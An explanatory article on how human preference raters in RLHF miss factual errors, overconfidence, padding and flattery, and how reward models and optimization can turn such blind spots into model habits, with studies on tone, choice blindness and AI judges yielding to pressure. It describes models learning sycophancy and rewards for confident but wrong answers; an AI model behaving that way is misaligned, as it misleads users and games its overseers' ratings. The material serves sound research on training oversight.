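# What human preference raters fail to penalize, and how it shapes trained AI models

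## What do preference raters do, and how do their choices train a model?

Preference raters compare answers from an AI system and record which one is better. Companies train AI assistants partly on these records. A language model that has only learned to predict text from the internet will often ignore an instruction or make up facts, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. People can often recognise one, though, so developers collect many thousands of human choices and train the model toward the kind of answer that people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, and in RLHF the scores come indirectly from people.

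This kind of training does not penalize a model for faults that raters let pass. Researchers have reported several such faults: factual errors, unwarranted confidence, padding, agreement with a user who is mistaken, and harms that are hard to see. The evidence is better for some than for others, and one well-known result failed to replicate in 2026.

### One rating task

Suppose a user writes that they are cooking at 2,500 metres, where they think water boils hotter, and asks how much to shorten the cooking time for pasta. Pasta actually needs longer there, because lower air pressure makes water boil at about 92 °C. Answer A includes a compliment to the user for thinking of this, repeats the mistake about hotter water, and gives neat numbered steps for cutting two minutes off the cooking time. Answer B consists of two plain sentences stating that water boils at a lower temperature up there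 and that the pasta will need a few minutes more than the packet says. A rater reads the prompt and both answers and picks one according to the job's instructions. The two answers and a record of the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

The best-documented real version of this task comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reproduces the rating screen and part of the instructions. Raters read the answers to a prompt one at a time, gave each an overall score from 1 to 7, and ticked yes or no on a list of specific defects, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers, between four and nine per prompt, from best to worst, and were encouraged to tie answers that seemed about equally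 good. A full ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them.

The printed instructions asked raters to judge whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. Raters were to mark down answers that rambled, made false statements, gave bad real-world advice or went along with a false premise. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, not just call the matter unclear. Raters following these instructions should rank Answer A lower.

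But those instructions, which usually ranked truth and harmlessness above helpfulness, were for the final evaluation of the finished model. When OpenAI collected the training data for InstructGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. A rater of the training data who preferred a useful answer with a small error may therefore have been following instructions.

Raters also have less information than the user. They did not write the prompt, so they have to guess what its writer wanted, a limitation that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't see how the pasta turns out. The raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such varied material, but raters can agree because they share a mistaken belief. Two raters who both think that water boils hotter on a mountain will agree about Answer A.

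### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. OpenAI chose them largely by how well they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and most had an undergraduate or master's degree, but none had a doctorate. The contractors were generalists who might judge a short story, a news summary and a piece of advice in the same session.

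Other raters work under different conditions. Crowdworkers pick up small tasks on an online platform, often with little contact with the people who set them. Experts, such as doctors or programmers, judge answers in their own field and can catch errors that a generalist cannot, but they are scarce and expensive. Ordinary users also rate answers when they press a thumbs-up button or vote between two answers. They know better than any contractor what they meant to ask, but they often ask because they do not know the answer. The user who wrote the pasta question, for example, already believes the mistake that Answer A repeats. Because these groups differ, a finding about one may not hold for another.

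### From choices to a reward

Developers cannot have people rate every answer that a model produces during training, so they usually use a reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number. The number predicts how much raters would like the answer.

Raters supply choices, not numbers, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

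P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Inverting the formula converts a win rate into a reward difference. If raters choose one answer over another 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

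Training adjusts the network so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Because the penalty depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding 10 to every reward would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, at the average reward of answers their contractors had written.

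The formula uses only how often raters chose an answer, not why they chose it. Suppose the correct answer wins 55% of the time. Every rater might lean slightly toward it, or one rater in ten might notice the error in the other answer and always reject it while the other nine choose at random (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). The reward difference is 0.20 in both cases, so an error that nine raters in ten overlook is treated the same as a mild difference in taste.

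Much of what a reward model learns seems to be common to many raters. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the held-out raters' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training set. The small gap suggests that one contractor's quirks have little effect on the model's predictions, but the model could still learn a blind spot that most contractors share.

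### Optimizing against the reward

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The language model, called the base policy before this step begins, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

Training on the reward alone tends to go wrong because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those the raters judged. A language model pushed hard enough toward high reward can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the base policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines the goal as expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much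 one probability distribution differs from another. In the idealized solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is the base policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Optimization pressure is how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and with enough of it a slight bias in the ratings can become a marked habit in the model.

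A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N, the base policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. With N = 1, this is the same as using the base policy alone. With N = 16, the chosen answer is on average at about the 94th percentile of the base policy's rewards. Raising N increases the optimization pressure. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

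### What part human ratings still play

Human preferences are no longer the only source of reward for training models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes two newer kinds of reward. When a program can check an answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding, the result of the check can serve as the reward. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge (a language model in place of a human rater) scores the answer on each criterion, and a program combines the scores into one number. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference judgments and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where answers cannot be checked automatically.

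When something goes wrong, where to look for the cause depends on where the reward came from. If a checker for mathematical proofs rewards bad ones, someone specified the checker badly. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a reward model trained on preferences favours bad answers, the bias reflects statistical patterns in the feedback.

Some recent experiments use almost no human input in training. In one experiment, *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 health prompts, with another language model scoring each answer against automatically generated rubrics. The test used expert-written rubrics for 500 further prompts, but the same scoring model graded those answers too. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, overall scores and code-based checks, and uses the preferences of three ordinary users only as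 a sanity check.

Recorded choices can still shape training earlier, when the AI judge itself is trained. The method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them, rewarding both when the judge picks the answer marked as preferred. If people made those choices, the judge is trained to match them even where people missed a flaw. This does not settle whether AI judges miss fewer flaws than people overall.

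The laboratories' own documents show that human rating continues, but not on what scale. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and testing report that accompanies the model), Anthropic says it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic also says there that the later training aims to make Claude behave in line with its constitution, a written statement of values. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. It adds that chats users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training, and that the company also trains on AI-generated data. The practice does not appear to have changed since. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card for Anthropic's November models in *Fable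 and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the section on training.

OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions ChatGPT conversations and data from vendors and "experienced professionals", but not preference ratings. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users, human trainers and researchers among its sources. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could mean grading by people, AI judges or programs. Neither company's European summary states how much of the training signal comes from human choices. Some of it clearly does at Anthropic, and probably at OpenAI too.

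### What counts as a missed fault

A missed fault is a defect that the rater's task required them to count against an answer, but that did not lower their judgment of it. A rater who marks an answer down for an error, but still prefers it because the alternative is far worse, has not missed that error. The instructions determine which defects count, so the same choice can be a mistake under one set of instructions and correct under another. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no instructions, so the term applies to them only loosely.

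Suppose the instructions ask for truth and for the correction of false premises, but a rater still picks Answer A. This can happen in three ways. The rater may have missed the error because they skimmed the answer or never learned how altitude affects boiling. They may have noticed it but given it almost no weight, because the question was only about pasta and the numbered steps were much easier to follow. Or they may have liked the error itself, because agreeing with the user felt courteous and Answer B's correction seemed like a put-down.

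All three cases produce the same preference pair, with A chosen and B rejected, but over many such pairs they affect the reward model differently. Raters who overlook an error or don't mind it give the reward model almost nothing to teach it to penalize errors, so it learns to reward whatever did sway them, such as the tidy steps. Raters who enjoy the agreement train it to reward agreeing with a mistaken user.

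## How can a missed fault be told apart from a genuine preference?

The recorded choice alone doesn't show whether the rater in the pasta example missed the error, noticed it but didn't care, or liked it. So researchers also compare raters' verdicts with ones they trust more, alter an answer to see whether the ratings change, or look for patterns across many choices.

### Comparing raters with gold labels

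Researchers can compare raters' judgments with gold labels, which are judgments treated as correct because they come from an answer key, a test, or careful experts without a time limit. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. This comparison works best for questions with a factual answer, such as the temperature at which water boils. It doesn't show why raters approved a wrong answer, because researchers can't distinguish a rater who missed the error from one who saw it and didn't care, unless they asked raters only to mark errors.

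Cecil and Freedman (2026) examined this question in *Beyond Majority Vote*, using chatbot answers to questions on cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked errors. GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors. Medical experts and trained fact-checkers ruled on the sections where the raters disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, 834 in all. In about 70% of the comparisons between a first-round rater and a medical expert, the expert found an error in a section that the rater had passed. The reverse happened less than 3% of the time. With fact-checkers, the figures were 64% and 5%. These are not general miss rates, because nearly all the sections were already suspected of containing errors.

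The experts were not a fully reliable standard either. Two of them judged 114 sections separately and disagreed on 22, or about one in five. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.05. That low value overstates their disagreement, because the experts saw errors almost everywhere in this pool and alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when one verdict dominates.

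Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, describe gold labels as proxies for a truth that may be unknown or contested. They point out that nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item. In practice, researchers have gold labels for a sample of items, and mostly for faults that someone can look up. Gold labels for faults like "too long" or "too flattering" are much harder to produce.

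### Changing one trait of an answer

Another approach is to compare ratings of two versions of an answer that differ in a single trait, as Tom Hosking and colleagues did with assertive wording. If each rater is randomly assigned one version, a difference in ratings can be attributed to the edit.

It is hard to correct a fault without changing anything else in the answer. Suppose a researcher corrects the sentence in Answer A about hotter water. The advice to cut two minutes no longer follows, so the steps have to change too, and the answer now contradicts the user instead of agreeing. If raters like the new version less, they may dislike the contradiction, the new advice or the loss of a tidy argument.

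Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, faced a similar problem with requests they considered equivalent. One was for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The other was for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first at 100 for harm and the second at 0, which is hard to defend. But the average scores across all raters were about 80 and 65, and a single researcher had judged the two prompts equivalent. Perhaps many raters saw a difference that the researcher did not.

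There is also a statistical trap. A fault that raters miss produces no difference in ratings, and so does an experiment that is too small. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for choices between two options:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, and n is the number of judgments, excluding ties, needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 56% win rate takes about 731 judgments. In the earlier example, one rater in ten notices an error and the rest choose at random, so the correct answer wins 55% of the time and researchers would need about 1,050 judgments. With 200, they could easily conclude that nobody notices the error.

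### Regressing choices on many traits

Researchers can also work with choices that people have already made. They measure many traits of each answer, such as its length, its number of errors and its use of lists, and fit a formula like this one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

Each d is the difference between A and B on one trait, and each w is the weight that best fits the recorded choices. A weight near zero for factual errors would suggest that raters don't penalize them. The same formula can include many faults, so a researcher can compare their weights.

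The regression weights are correlations, however, and traits tend to occur together. More detailed answers make more claims, so they tend to contain more errors, and raters may like the detail. If the regression leaves out detail, raters' liking for it can cancel out their dislike of errors, and the regression will show no penalty for errors even though raters do penalize them. Some traits, such as agreement with the user, are also faults only in certain contexts, so studies of agreement have to grade each case by whether the user's claim was valid.

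In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used a similar regression on ratings rather than choices. They had 100 people score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, then related the scores to features of the prompts. They dropped features that overlapped too closely with others, which helps separate the effects of the features they measured but doesn't account for features they left out. The remaining 42 features explained about 27% of the variation. Child harm and criminal activity were associated with higher scores, while psychological and social harm were associated with lower ones.

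Li and colleagues told participants to use their own values. The task therefore did not require them to count psychological harm heavily, and the low scores for it are not clear evidence of a missed fault. If a company had given the same people a written policy that ranked psychological harm alongside physical harm, the same scores would have suggested that they were missing a fault.

### Why agreement between raters is a poor check

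Most teams check their raters by giving the same item to several people and seeing whether they agree. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers, argue that this tests reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result again) and not validity (whether the result is correct). Raters may agree because they share a mistaken belief or misread the instructions in the same way.

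Taking a majority vote can make things worse. Suppose each of five raters independently misses an error with probability 0.6. The majority misses it when three, four or five of them do:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If five raters each independently have a 60% chance of missing an error, the majority will miss it 68% of the time. That figure rises to 75% with 11 raters and about 98% with 101. Voting helps only when the typical rater is more likely than not to catch the error. If each rater has a 40% chance of missing it, the majority of five will miss it 32% of the time.

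Agreement between raters can rise as they get worse at catching errors. Two raters who each independently miss an error 60% of the time will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If they each miss it 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time. Training them to catch half of such errors would lower their agreement to 50%, so a manager who looked only at agreement might cancel the training.

Cecil and Freedman's data show a similar pattern. Pairs of first-round raters agreed about 85% of the time, almost always that a section had no error. All the raters agreed on 77% of the sections, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of those. Yet GPT-5 alone flagged 389 sections, and the experts and fact-checkers found errors in most of the pool that included them. Neither the raters nor GPT-5 marked an error in another 35 sections, where the researchers had reason to expect one because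 of how they had prompted the chatbot.

The minority's marks often contain the useful information. In the example with five raters, the chance that at least one of them catches the error is 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), so a team that sends every lone objection to an expert will find far more errors than a team that takes a vote. It will also send the expert many false alarms. The 92% figure holds only if the raters miss errors independently. If they all miss the same ones because they share a misconception or a time limit, the chance falls to 40%, the same as for a single rater.

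*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that taking a majority vote among human raters raised their agreement with language models by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. The paper notes that this gain need not mean greater accuracy, and its data come from text labelling rather than preferences. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which have no particular direction, from systematic errors, which push results one way and can bias a study even when agreement is high.

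How many raters an item needs depends on what researchers want to know. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used rating patterns from real datasets to simulate comparisons between two models, varying how the ratings were split between more items and more raters per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer gave a repeatable result on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) add that more items help more than more raters when only the majority verdict matters, and that extra raters are useful when researchers want the whole range of opinion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports using more items when ranking systems, since one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

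Some estimates are higher. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026), even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters for one chatbot-safety dataset from 40 to 100. All of these figures concern random variation. Adding raters reduces its effect but doesn't correct a mistake they share, such as believing that water boils hotter on a mountain.

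### Asking raters for their reasons

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason to distrust people's explanations of why they chose an answer. It adapts a 2005 experiment in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. The 2005 participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

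Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer by itself on a new page and asked why they had chosen it. On four trials per person, this was the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

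The 91% overstates how completely people lost track of their preferences. In 34.5% of the swap trials, the reason they wrote still fitted the answer they had chosen. In 21% it fitted the substitute, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so a few may have noticed and not said so. The page also hid the other answer, whereas many rating platforms keep it on screen.

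An unnoticed swap doesn't prove that the first choice was wrong or arbitrary, because someone can choose for good reasons and forget the choice moments later, among twenty similar ones. The experiment gives more reason to doubt the explanations raters give. A rater who calls an answer accurate may not have checked it, and in some of these trials raters said this about an answer they hadn't picked.

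Wu also tried the trick on 15 language models acting as AI judges, all of them well behind today's leading models. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could look back at their own explanations, which made the error easy to notice. When Wu had them give only a choice, without an explanation, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective, with a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models Wu had tested cleanly, when Wu told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider.

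### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu then tested the effect of unreliable choices by training reward models on about 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of them. The average margin, the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, fell by half at 16.3% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

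The Bradley–Terry formula largely explains the contrast. If raters pick one answer over another 90% of the time, the difference in reward is about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, that answer wins 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the difference drops to about 1.05. The difference has more than halved, but the better answer still has the higher reward, and accuracy depends only on which answer's reward is higher.

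Halving every reward would shrink the margins without changing which answers best-of-N picks, but the damaged reward models also ranked answers less accurately. Wu used them to choose among up to 64 candidate answers for each of 200 prompts, and graded the selections with the undamaged model. The benefit shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and vanished at 50%, while the damaged models' own scores kept rising with N. The correlation between answer length and reward also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact.

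Randomly swapping preference labels is a poor way to simulate missed faults. It weakens everything a model learns from the labels, including the preference for clear writing, whereas raters who consistently overlook errors remove only the penalty for errors. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal the missing penalty, because the same kind of rater supplied the test labels and overlooked the same errors.

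### Ratings given without a real opinion

Sometimes there may be no preference to find. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no view, and they call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in preference rating. They propose checking whether a rater

- gives the same item a similar score on different occasions,
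- gives similar scores when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't,
- makes the same choice when two answers trade places, and
- takes compatible positions on related items.

They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, and found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes. One rater, for example, gave the same polite greeting 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and could have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. They attributed one case to a real but unsettled opinion.

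Ghafouri and colleagues blamed the remaining four on carelessness or confusion. In one of them, the chatbot had merely repeated the user's question, and the same rater scored it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, which is close to direct evidence of a missed fault. Because they started from inconsistent ratings and sorted them by their own reading of the content, the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

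For the second check, Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. They then computed an inconsistency ratio for each rater by dividing how much the person's scores varied within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, by how much they would vary across random groups of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

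That last number is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which describes a simulation with panels of five raters. In it, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters took part, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11%, so the headline figure seems either to combine the two counts or to rest on fewer prompts. Many of the prompts are also borderline by design, so even a random split of the raters would flip some verdicts. The ratio is a questionable measure of consistency too, because PluriHarms includes mild and severe prompts on similar themes, and a rater who carefully tells them apart will have scores that vary a lot within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

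Consistency checks can expose a rater who missed a fault because they were distracted on one occasion, but a rater who firmly believes that water boils hotter on a mountain will choose Answer A every time and pass the check.

### Disagreement over values

Li and colleagues, who collected the PluriHarms ratings, instead see much of the disagreement as legitimate differences between people, which a majority verdict erases. Participants with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% with interactions between traits included, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Ghafouri and colleagues found that similar traits barely predict how inconsistent a rater is. The two findings are compatible, since a person's background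 can affect how harmful they find something without affecting how consistently they rate it.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers better evidence that raters can see the same thing and judge it differently. It uses a hate-speech dataset in which raters highlighted the words behind their labels. The words two raters highlighted overlapped about as much when their labels differed (an average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when their labels matched (0.57). The raters who disagreed had apparently read the posts with similar care but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

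Highlighting could help with preference ratings too. If the rater in the pasta example marked the sentence about hotter water as false and chose Answer A anyway, that would rule out ignorance and skimming. The choice could still be a missed fault, but a fact-checking tool would not help, because the rater already knew the sentence was false.

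## Do raters notice factual errors, and does a confident tone hide them?

Raters can notice an error and still give it little weight against an answer's merits, so *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested the two separately. It measured how much a factual error lowers an answer's overall score, and how many errors crowdworkers find when asked to look for them. Factual errors lowered the scores only modestly. Crowdworkers found a minority of the errors, and the smallest share when the answer had a confident tone.

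### How much an error costs an answer

To test how heavily raters weigh errors, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to three kinds of prompt: summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or explain how to do something. Four language models of the time wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference answers from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained each of ten types of error, including repetition, irrelevance, refusal of a reasonable request, false statements, and inconsistency with the request (such as a summary that changes what the article said). A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

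The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors, where each error type's weight is the number of points it takes off. Refusal lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less. Four types had zero weight, but this means little because they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers.

The low weight for factual errors does not yet show that raters missed them. Nobody had told the people giving overall scores to check facts. The regression also includes only the errors that other crowdworkers marked, and those marks were unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers agreed at 0.64 about factual errors, compared with 0.94 about refusals, which are easy to spot.

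When crowdworkers mark factual errors inaccurately, errors seem to lower ratings less than they really do. Suppose one answer in five contains a factual error, and crowdworkers mark 5% of answers as having one but are right about only half of those. About 18% of the unmarked answers then also contain an error, so comparing the ratings of marked and unmarked answers would show only about a third of an error's real effect. This may explain some of the contrast between refusals and factual errors.

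Inattention doesn't seem to be the explanation. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. But crowdworkers also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than usual, although neither fault depends on the prompt and the instructions said to judge truth in absolute terms. They had apparently decided that the answer was bad and then found errors to match. Raters could likewise report fewer errors in an answer that makes a good first impression.

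When crowdworkers marked errors on a checklist, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the checklist.

### What an assertive tone does to error-spotting

In their other experiment, Hosking and colleagues added an instruction to the start of some prompts. In some cases they told the model to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. In others they told it to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it were very knowledgeable, or to use very simple or very complex language. Five models wrote 1,500 answers in all, and crowdworkers marked the errors without seeing the added instructions.

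This time the three authors also carefully labelled 300 answers for each error type, to serve as gold labels. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so a factual error they did not mark counts as a missed fault. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked, excluding refusals.

| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, authors |
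|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

If the authors' labels are right and their sample is representative, the false approval rate for factual errors was at least 79% when no tone was requested. This is a minimum because it assumes that every mark the crowdworkers made was correct. The minimum was 91% for assertive answers and 43% for hesitant ones. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers marked.

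These rates describe small panels, and individual crowdworkers probably did somewhat better. In the experiment on overall scores, four people judged each answer and the researchers took the most common verdict, counting a tie as half an error. The experiment on tone used a similar procedure. If raters work independently and raise no false alarms, a panel whose members each catch 30% of errors will catch

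0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + ½ × 6 × 0.3² × 0.7² ≈ 0.22

which is close to the 21% that the table implies for answers with no requested tone. The same calculation gives about 19% per person for assertive answers.

The evidence that crowdworkers undercount errors is strong, but the size of the tone effect is uncertain because the counts are small. The researchers' 300 labels cover five versions of the instruction, which leaves about 60 answers for each. Their percentages correspond to roughly 12 factual errors with no requested tone, 14 in assertive answers and 6 in hesitant ones. The crowdworkers' drop from 4.3% to 2.2% amounts to about six answers out of 300. Two other results support the tone effect. Inconsistencies follow the same pattern, and the pattern also appears when the researchers ignore the hidden instructions and group answers by how assertive other crowdworkers found them.

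The hidden instructions also changed more than the tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which would explain why the authors found fewer errors in them, but not why crowdworkers found more. Crowdworkers marked 7.1% of hesitant answers as factually wrong, compared with 4.3% of answers with no requested tone. Uncertain wording seems to have made them suspicious of text that was generally more accurate.

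Looking up facts takes time, and these crowdworkers worked quickly. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they had to consider at least seven types of error for each answer.

Hosking and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly raters scored it, where 1 would be a perfect match. For complexity, the correlation was 0.53. They caution that the direction of cause is unclear, since assertive answers may really be better, or good answers may seem assertive. Adding to the doubt, raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and people usually find a good answer persuasive. The table is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers set the tone of those answers themselves.

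### Errors that people could have checked

People might catch more errors if checking were easy. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers, most of them students, 20 minutes to work through questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. For each question, they read one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person, in random order. They rated both for correctness and other qualities, then chose the one they preferred. They could search the web, except for Stack Overflow, and run the code, and all 12 ran at least some of it.

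The programmers still accepted wrong answers as right 39% of the time. That is much lower than the false approval rates in Hosking's experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Their average ratings did reflect the errors, at 4.41 out of 5 for the correctness of the human answers and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They also preferred the human answer 65% of the time.

The programmers in this experiment preferred ChatGPT's answer about 20 times, and 77% of those answers were wrong. Choosing ChatGPT's answers at random would have given about 63%, because it answered five of the eight questions wrongly. With so few choices, the difference could easily be chance.

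Seven of the 12 said afterwards that ChatGPT's thorough, logical explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how well people knew a topic and whether they missed an error. The sample may have been too small to detect one. Wu's experiment on swapped answers is also a reason not to rely heavily on people's explanations of their own choices.

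Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of answers from ChatGPT and people. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", but not significantly more words of certainty, such as "always". They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions, but that figure is out of date because ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5. Their findings about what programmers overlooked are less tied to that model.

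Citations are even easier to check, since the reader only has to click. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two AI systems that could search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it, or was irrelevant to it. The researchers added the counts of these three types of citation to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes.

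Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. The researchers normalized the differences in citation counts, and an answer one normalized unit ahead in either kind would win about 57% of votes, other things being equal. Voters seem to have rewarded citations without much regard to whether they supported the answer's claims.

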